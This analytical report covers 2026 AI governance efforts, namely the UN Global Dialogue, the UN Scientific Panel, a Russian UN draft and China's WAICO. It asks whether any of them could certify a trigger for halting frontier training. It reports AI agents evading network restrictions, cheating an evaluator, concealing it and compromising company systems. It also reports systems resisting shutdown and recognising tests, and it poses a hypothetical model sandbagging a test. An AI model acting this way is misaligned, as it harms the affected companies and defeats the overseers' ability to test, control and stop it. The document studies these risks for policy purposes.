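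Even so, some researchers hoped the Dialogue could help lead to rules on frontier models. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that it deliver a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", with a common framework for evaluating frontier AI as its first annex. The Scientific Panel and national regulators would help write the framework, which would include shared risk categories and "disclosure thresholds", presumably to determine when a developer has to reveal information. A treaty could build on the common tests, though the thresholds would not require anyone to stop training. In the Alder case, the American and Chinese institutes would have had less to argue about if they had already agreed on how to test a model.

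### The first meeting in Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before the meeting, López said the process aimed to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The Co-Chairs had spent six months consulting governments, companies and campaigners, and the UN (2026) counted more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

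The Co-Chairs' Summary puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, instead reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. At a civil society event covered by the Global Network Initiative, Tammsaar put the number of participants at 2,200.

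The most important absence for a conditional treaty was the United States. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, describe it as a decision to stay outside the Dialogue or at its edges. They see some value in a forum that the United States does not dominate, since other countries get more room.

The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report on the first day. The programme also had four thematic discussions, which the UN formed by grouping the resolution's seven themes:

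1. AI's opportunities and implications
2. Bridging AI divides, including open models
3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the compatibility of national approaches
4. Human rights, including transparency and human oversight

Loss of control could have come up in the discussion of safe AI, or in the discussion of human rights as a question of human oversight. Aneja and Gupta criticise the order of the themes. They argue that putting opportunities and access before safety and rights reflects an assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself.

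UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by warning that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. The IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. By including red lines, he called for prohibitions in front of most of the world's governments. Those prohibitions would apply from the outset, however, so a government could endorse all four priorities without accepting that a later danger sign should halt training.

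Tammsaar was more cautious when he spoke to the press that day. He called the risks "very real" but said that governments had to manage them without stopping innovation, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Media stakeout* (2026). He mentioned his teenage daughter, who does her homework with an AI agent, and said, "We cannot stop this." The remark is notable because he was about to help write the summary. But it is weak evidence of his view on halting future training, because he was talking about AI that people already use, which a conditional treaty would mostly leave alone.

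### Red lines and the Co-Chairs' Summary

The Co-Chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in full in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
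- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

These paragraphs contain no threshold, red line, reference to loss of control, method of verification or proposal for a treaty. The first mentions risks, but not the possibility that any could be too great to accept. The fourth comes closest to common rules, but it calls only for more coherence among existing initiatives and for work to "identify areas of possible convergence".

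López and Tammsaar were looking for points on which views were converging, so they could have left out a demand made by a dozen delegations. The omission of red lines and thresholds indicates that the Co-Chairs did not see broad support for them. It does not establish that governments rejected them, because nobody put either to a vote.

Five civil society coalitions had tried to get stronger language into the summary. In recommendations published on 31 July in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the Co-Chairs to back "clear prohibitions or moratoria" wherever AI poses an unacceptable threat to human rights, and cited a 2024 General Assembly resolution in support. Their examples included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control, and systems that make chemical,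 biological or nuclear threats significantly worse.

Most of these are uses of AI that campaigners already consider unacceptable. The last example is different because a developer might discover only through testing that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon. Ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 had named almost the same danger, along with models that evade human oversight. The coalitions left evasion of oversight off their list, but said the list was only illustrative. Two of their examples concerned lethal force and targeting, which the Co-Chairs could easily decline because the Dialogue's mandate is non-military.

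The coalitions also asked for a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. Precaution generally means acting against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. In a conditional treaty, it would put the burden of proof on the developer. The four areas of convergence include the coalitions' concern for human rights, but not precaution or prohibitions.

In mid-August, Aneja and Gupta argued that the forum's design was the problem. The UN can bring people together, they wrote, but it lacks the authority to turn dialogue into enforceable commitments. Many of the harms under discussion were already well documented, so they wanted the Dialogue to separate these from questions that needed more debate and to press for mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. They also thought the Dialogue paid too little attention to who was responsible for the harms,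 including the companies building frontier models.

They are right about the mandate, but it is harder to see how the Dialogue could follow their advice under it. The Dialogue could record demands for enforceable rules, and even agree that such rules are a priority, but other bodies would have to write and enforce them. Tammsaar seemed to expect something like this when he said he hoped the meeting would produce coalitions to carry its agenda forward.

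Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* was somewhat more positive and described the UN forum as advancing. It found general agreement across that summer's meetings that AI needs independent evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes. Such evaluators could help decide whether a conditional treaty's trigger has occurred, particularly if governments distrust one another's institutes.

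### The vote on Russia's draft resolution

On 24 November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. One of its 13 paragraphs says that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

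The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, says the draft also calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes a few states and companies monopolising the technology. None of the accounts of the draft mentions a capability threshold or a duty to halt training.

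The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour, as Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports. The opponents gave several reasons, which EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises from the UN's press release:

- **The United States** said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
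- **The European Union**, represented by Ireland, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had taken place.
- **Canada**, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said that its objections were mainly procedural.
- **The United Kingdom** said that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.

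The EU was probably referring to the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments had agreed in 2025 that the Co-Chairs would consult everyone before that review, and a resolution in November 2026 could settle some of the language in advance. Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any existing process. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused the opponents of using pretexts to delay important decisions.

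Some governments outside the Western group had reservations too. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

Reports disagree on the number of abstentions. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) and other Russian outlets give 42, while EconoTimes gives 47. The higher figure is more likely because it comes from an account based on the UN's press release and brings the number of states taking part to 183, the same as in that day's vote on sand and dust storms. However, EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution, so it may have copied the wrong number. The result is the same either way, because only votes for and against count in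 such decisions.

The vote is weak evidence of whether governments would accept a conditional treaty. Norway voted against Russia's draft two months after it and Finland launched a call for control of frontier AI models, so countries that opposed the draft did not necessarily oppose stricter control. Those that supported it were not necessarily willing to halt training, either. The argument was mainly about access to technology and who would shape the UN's work on AI.

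Governments created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025, but fifteen months later the same governments could not agree on a resolution supporting them. That makes agreement in 2027 look harder, because a text that required companies to stop training would commit them to far more.

A divided vote can still lead to a treaty. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start drafting a cybercrime convention that Russia had proposed and the United States and the EU opposed. Five years later it adopted the finished treaty without a vote. The AI draft does not start treaty negotiations, and it remains a committee recommendation until the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December 2026, adopts it.

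The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, have to find the "common understandings" that resolution 79/325 requires. The resolution does not specify whether this means consensus. If consensus is required, a single government could keep any mention of a threshold out of the text. If a majority is enough, it could include one without the United States, but the US government, whose companies would most often have to stop, would not have promised anything.

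## The UN scientific panel on AI

Even if governments agreed on a threshold, someone would have to announce that a model had crossed it. The obvious candidate within the UN is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created alongside the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325. The Panel can publish a warning whenever it chooses, without asking governments to approve the wording. But it cannot require a company to give it access to a model, and no state has to act on what it publishes.

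In September 2026 the Panel's co-chair announced that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system. The announcement was only a warning because no conditional treaty was in force. Under such a treaty, the finding might have led to a training run being halted.

### Members and mandate

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years from February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates. The UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO first reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists two members each from the United States, China and Germany, and one each from 34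 other countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel.

One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the scientific report for the AI summits, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. In June 2026 Ressa told the General Assembly that it had given the world its "first standing independent scientific body on AI", according to an automatic transcript from the UN.

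The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said it would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote.

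The complaint about transparency has some substance, because the three bodies that reviewed the candidates also provide staff for the Panel's secretariat. The complaint about authority is harder to support, because the resolution gives the Panel no authority over anyone. That complaint would be stronger if the Panel could trigger a halt, because most of the companies that might have to stop are American and the United States has already voted against appointing the Panel's members.

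The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and for thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are needed. Both must synthesise and analyse existing research. Members can explain how well a safeguard works, for example, but should not tell governments to adopt it. UN India's explainer *AI explained* describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

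This rule might stop the Panel from certifying a trigger, depending on how the treaty defines the trigger. Under the Observatory's 2025 provisions, development pauses when an institute finds a model's risk unacceptable. That is partly a judgement about how much danger people should tolerate, which a non-prescriptive body would struggle to make. A measurable threshold would be easier for the Panel to certify. In the invented case, it could report that Alder 5 had completed 27 of the 50 research projects, and the duty to stop would come from the treaty. The Panel would still have to stay out of military AI, as the Dialogue does.

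### The report of July 2026

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. It found rapid progress in abilities including writing code and reasoning in mathematics and science. In one study it cited, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision) will soon complete work that takes programmers days or weeks.

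Press coverage overstated the scope of this finding. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, reported that the complexity of AI's tasks in general was doubling at that rate. The Panel had written only about certain software tasks, and it still listed complex, multi-step projects among AI's weaknesses. A treaty that halts training when AI can do research unaided would need evidence from tasks much closer to research.

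The Panel gave little of that evidence in its executive summary. It mentioned AI research only in passing, listing "the development of AI itself" among the areas where AI has useful applications. According to The Straits Times, the Panel also expected self-improving AI to become more deeply embedded in the economy. Neither statement specifies a level of ability that a treaty could use as a trigger.

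The panel's members were more direct about control, writing that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation.

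This last finding is a serious problem for any trigger based on test scores. If Alder 5 could detect it was taking the fifty-project test, it might complete 24 projects instead of 27, and training would continue. Testers would then have to establish that the model was performing as well as it could, which is harder than counting finished projects.

The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Scher and colleagues at MIRI make nearly the same argument against waiting for a trigger. Barten could reply that governments can at least agree in advance on what they will do, so that they lose no more time once the evidence arrives. But the Panel found that the institutions for independent assessment were still "embryonic" and that most countries, including many rich ones,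 lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. It noted that leading developers had begun to restrict the release of models that exceeded risk thresholds, but the companies had set those thresholds themselves.

The panel's 40 members called the report a "broad consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. That is sensible for a report on a whole field. It would cause trouble in a report on whether Alder must stop, because a state resisting the halt would want to know which members disagreed.

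### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief concerned a single event. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Panel's web page for the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

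The Panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research on AI agents, and did not investigate the incident itself. OpenAI had brought in METR and another group, Redwood Research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was meant to be brief and to answer a specific set of questions. METR itself had said explicitly that the review was not a comprehensive search for root causes.

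The brief's main argument depends on a distinction between mistakes and misalignment. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and a more competent system will make fewer such mistakes. Misalignment means that a capable system consistently acts toward a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Greater ability can make this worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel calling the incident a documented example of misalignment. The agents had pursued a goal that nobody had assigned, which was to cheat on the evaluation, and had broken out of their test environment in the process.

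The Panel based this partly on what the agents wrote while working. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reports that the agents described the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, and that the record of their behaviour shows they carried them out anyway and tried to conceal them. The Panel also found ordinary security failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Better security might therefore have prevented the breach without changing what the agents were trying to do.

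In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named the three conditions that researchers had warned about: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, the agents were out of control only temporarily, if at all, because people stopped them. The Panel argued that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can stop more capable ones.

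The members were confident about the incident but gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They wrote that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. They also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That is a fair account of the science, but a treaty like Barten's needs a risk estimate, and the members could not say whether the risk was above or below the yearly limit he had suggested.

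The Panel offered options rather than recommendations, drawing on aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity. They included incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, and the Panel also discussed civil liability and insurance. Neither its summary nor its press release contains a threshold at which companies should stop training. Incident reporting would be the most useful option for a treaty, because whoever had to certify that the treaty's trigger had been met would need the reports, and the Panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member, warned that practices from other industries may not be enough as agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor.

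### An objection to the Panel's reading

Two weeks later, three AI researchers disputed the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its rules weakly. They think the Panel moved the blame from OpenAI to its model.

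Tucker and colleagues also object to reading an agent's written reasoning as a record of its intentions, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and context. The Panel had explained that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. But Tucker and colleagues found a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group, which sounds like a claim about motives.

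The criticism of the language is fair. It matters more for the design of a treaty than for the finding that the agents broke out and concealed what they had done, because records of their behaviour can support that finding. If the treaty were triggered by the discovery of a misaligned goal, a company could use the same argument to blame its own poor security and promise a quick fix. A trigger based on a capability or on an event, such as agents breaking into another company's systems, would leave less room for that dispute.

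Tucker and colleagues prefer corporate liability, which they say already justifies action without any contested claims about catastrophe. That seems right for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, since a court can make OpenAI pay for damaged servers. But the Panel had noted that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover. A conditional treaty is mainly meant for losses of that size, such as a permanent loss of control, which a court can't undo.

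### Could the Panel certify a trigger?

The Panel's greatest weakness is its lack of access. The resolution lets members consult outside experts informally, but gives them no right to test unreleased models, enter a laboratory or demand its records. In the Hugging Face case, members had material to work with because two companies disclosed what had happened and one of them invited investigators. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, outsiders might have learned much less. A halt in training has to happen before release, when only the developer and the testers it admits can see the model.

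The Panel was quick by UN standards. Its members took office in February, reported in July and published the brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. But the agents had begun in May, four months before the brief. By the Panel's figures for software tasks, two months is between a quarter and a half of the time AI's abilities take to double. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says the next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027, so an urgent finding before then would have to come in a brief.

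The resolution doesn't prevent that. The Panel decides when a brief is necessary, and it published the first as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were arriving in New York. Two days later, Bengio briefed the Security Council. But the resolution doesn't specify how members would settle a disagreement over an urgent finding, or who would have to respond to the finding.

The Panel does fairly well on independence. UN officials support its work but, according to the press release, do not direct the science or approve the findings. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests throughout their terms. The rules exclude UN employees but not employees of AI companies, and they encourage companies to help fund the Panel and the Dialogue, as long as the contributions are public. These arrangements are reasonable for a body that reviews research. A body that could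 stop a company's most valuable project would need stricter ones, because a single member's shares or consulting contract could become grounds for rejecting the body's decisions.

The AI Panel is usually compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Both review existing research and aim to inform policy without prescribing it. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping global warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, but the report did not legally require any state to cut emissions. Legal duties on climate come from treaties that governments negotiate separately. The IPCC is slower than the AI Panel because its main assessments take years and governments approve the summaries line by line. That approval makes it awkward for governments to disown the findings later. The AI Panel's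 members can publish within weeks, but any government can say it never agreed to the findings.

### Other ways to certify a trigger

Public health offers a model with more authority. The binding International Health Regulations let the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts. The committee was divided over the new coronavirus when it first met in January 2020, and the head of the WHO declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. Because one official had the power to decide, the disagreement caused a delay instead of a deadlock. But the recommendations that follow a declaration do not bind states. A conditional treaty would give its certifier more power than governments have given the WHO, and that power would apply to companies that governments consider vital to their economies and security.

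Governments could also do most of the monitoring themselves. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes how the WHO and the UN's nuclear and civil aviation agencies give states a framework for assessing risks, and the states collect the data. The UN can then collate the reports and ask follow-up questions. This would be cheap, and national AI institutes already have some of the access that the Panel lacks. But self-monitoring would not help if China distrusted an American decision to clear Alder.

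A treaty could also assign the warning and the decision to different bodies, as the EU's AI Act does with its scientific panel and the European Commission. National institutes would test the models, an international panel would check the institutes' methods and results, and a council of member states would declare whether the trigger had occurred. The scientists could then avoid prescribing policy.

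Nobody has created the council that arrangement requires, or given the international panel the access it would need to the institutes' raw results. If each council member had a veto, the United States or China could block a halt to its own company's training. The raw results may contain commercial secrets or instructions for a cyberattack, and for Alder 5, Washington would have to send them to a panel that includes Chinese and Russian experts.

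## China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

While UN members were setting up the Panel and the Dialogue, China was founding its own organisation. Twenty-nine states signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and by November 38 had signed. The agreement is a treaty, unlike a summit declaration or a General Assembly resolution, but it mainly commits its members to running an organisation that spreads AI skills and technology. A lawyer's analysis of its articles describes no trigger and no duty to stop training.

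China's own policy documents are more direct about losing control of AI than the WAICO agreement appears to be.

### From Li Qiang's proposal to the Shanghai agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make AI development and governance open, inclusive and equitable. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. At the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind the "if-then commitments" of 2024, supported an international consortium on emerging risks. It was reasonable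 at the time to expect safety rules to be among the new body's first tasks.

Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. According to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) by CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had formally presented it to a meeting of foreign leaders. Xi hoped the organisation would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The founding agreement lists the same three items, almost word for word, among the organisation's functions.

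TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that until the signing ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and António Guterres attended. Xi announced the organisation the next day and, in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called it an answer to "the call of the Global South". Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, and another had signed by November.

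Signing made these states founding members, but the agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's came first, when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved the text, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November. Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but its entry into force remains unconfirmed. The site gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third state, so it may have confused the two dates.

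### The agreement and the four questions

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the main articles in August. According to Magliveras (2026), Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all
- to expand international cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment
- to narrow the gap between countries by making AI technology and services more accessible
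- to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI

The fourth purpose is broad enough to cover loss of control, but the list of activities in Article 3 does not mention risk. WAICO will match countries that need AI products with countries that supply them, help members build skills, and encourage joint research and open-source software. It will also align members' strategies, rules and standards, support UN work on AI governance, and cooperate with other organisations. These activities cover only civilian AI, as does the UN Dialogue. The list includes no event or measurement that would trigger an obligation.

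The agreement creates two bodies that might decide whether a conditional treaty's trigger had occurred. The Council, made up of the member states, makes decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out. In Magliveras's account, neither body tests AI models, and he describes no procedure for reporting incidents or calling an emergency meeting. But the Council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could set up a working group on dangerous capabilities without amending the agreement.

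The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, it can adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and 18 votes are enough if exactly 26 vote. Magliveras mentions no veto, so in principle the other members could outvote China, unlike in the UN Security Council, where China can veto substantive decisions. This seems less likely in practice, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and supplies much of what the members hope to get from it.

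Magliveras is more worried about the opposite case, in which only three states ratify. Two of them would then make a quorum, and he warns that a single vote could carry a decision. The other state would have to abstain, because one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. He is right that an organisation with 38 signatories could have only three members for its first months.

The clearest duty he describes for members is to pay annual contributions, which the Council sets on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Council can also accept money from companies and individuals if this doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. If the Council ever had to judge a donor's model, the donation would raise the same doubts as company funding for the UN Panel.

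On the fourth question, the WAICO agreement binds the states that ratify it, and a member must give at least a year's notice to leave, twice as long as Miotti's draft treaty requires. The agreement has more legal force than the summit declarations, but it does less about a trigger than the Seoul ministers, who at least planned to look for one.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a new treaty. He argues that the UN's present initiatives can't lead to binding rules on AI, so the UN would find it hard to ignore any that WAICO wrote. But the functions he lists are to "align and coordinate" rules and to "build policy consensus". States usually use such language for cooperation that each of them is free to refuse. WAICO's Council would need a much clearer grant of power to order a member to halt a training run.

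He leaves at least eight articles undiscussed, and one of them could contain an emergency procedure. They are unlikely to include a duty to halt training, because that would be the most remarkable provision in the treaty, and a lawyer asking whether WAICO could make binding rules would be very unlikely to omit it.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The 29 original signatories were:

- **Asia:** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
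- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Belarus, Russia and Serbia

The eight countries that followed at the end of July were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (CGAIG, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

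According to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, no G7 country or EU member was among the original signatories. None was among the eight that followed either. India also stayed out, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its partners in the BRICS group of large emerging economies, signed. Ludovika, the blog of a Hungarian university, attributes India's absence partly to the membership of Pakistan, which relies heavily on Chinese weapons. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand did not join its neighbours in signing.

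Only two of the 37 states that founded WAICO, Kenya and Indonesia, were among the 27 that had discussed a trigger when they planned at Seoul to develop risk thresholds.

The membership also limits what a safety rule adopted by WAICO could achieve. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China, cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population, but adds that most have limited technological capabilities. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a halt agreed in the Council would stop Chinese developers and almost nobody else. China would have little reason to accept it while American training continued.

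### Why China puts access first

American export controls partly explain China's support for equal access to technology. They restrict its supply of advanced chips, so the principle also serves its most pressing interest. In Shanghai, Xi openly criticised restrictions on the export of semiconductors and other sensitive technologies, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. He also warned against "overstretching the national security concept".

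It also makes parts of a conditional treaty look suspicious to Beijing. Officials there could see the Observatory's proposed checks on chip sales and customs records, which Washington may consider neutral verification tools, as export controls under another name, run by the countries that already control the chips.

China also has a commercial reason. Its leading companies release many of their models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and alter them. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak think tank, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes a strategy of making such models the global default, especially in countries where cost and access matter more than small gains in performance. She doubts the strategy will be profitable, because nobody can charge much for a model that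 everyone can download.

Open weights are a serious problem for a halt. In the invented case, suppose that Alder's Chinese competitor improves its model until it also completes 27 of the 50 research projects, and that the company has already published the weights. A Chinese institute could stop further training at the company, but people in dozens of countries would have copies and could continue training them. A treaty would have to require testing before publication and might have to prohibit publishing the most capable models. These restrictions would conflict with WAICO's function of encouraging an open-source ecosystem.

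The preference for sovereign equality predates WAICO. SESEC traces the organisation to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023 and which combines respect for national sovereignty with the idea of AI as a global public good. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, criticises the sovereignty part, arguing that in practice it means deferring to state control of information and freeing governments from international human rights law. The principle is harder to reconcile with inspectors who can enter a laboratory and examine a model's inner workings than with each state testing its own companies.

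China is not necessarily imposing its priorities on reluctant members, since a government with few chips and engineers can use training places now but has no immediate use for a promise to halt frontier training. Xi offered 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, a figure also given in CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the notes to a Tsinghua University podcast. According to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global report, the offer also included regional cooperation centres and a Chinese weather warning system for 30 countries, and Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power.

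### Loss of control in China's own texts

China recognises extreme risks in its AI policy. In its 2023 initiative, which it resubmitted to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025), it mentions risks that are hard to foresee and asks states to give development and security equal weight. It also calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025 on the day Li proposed WAICO, is more practical. It calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, regulation that varies with the level of risk, and shared information and emergency responses when threats appear. Several of these would be useful parts of a conditional treaty. But the plan does not specify what event would trigger an emergency response or where one level of risk ends and the next begins, and it does not require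 any government to stop anything.

China's domestic guidance goes furthest in describing the danger. In September 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published the first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI systems might one day acquire outside resources by themselves, replicate, and try to take control from humans. Ministers at Seoul had described nearly the same danger four months earlier, in a statement that China did not join. The framework's second edition, in 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

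Official attention seems to have increased since then. China's AI regulator drew attention to loss-of-control and biological risks in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework the same month, shortly before Xi met Donald Trump. These frameworks are guidance for developers and regulators, and a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them.

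In May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia sets its thresholds itself and cannot order anyone to stop when a model crosses one, so these findings are warnings, much like the UN Panel's brief.

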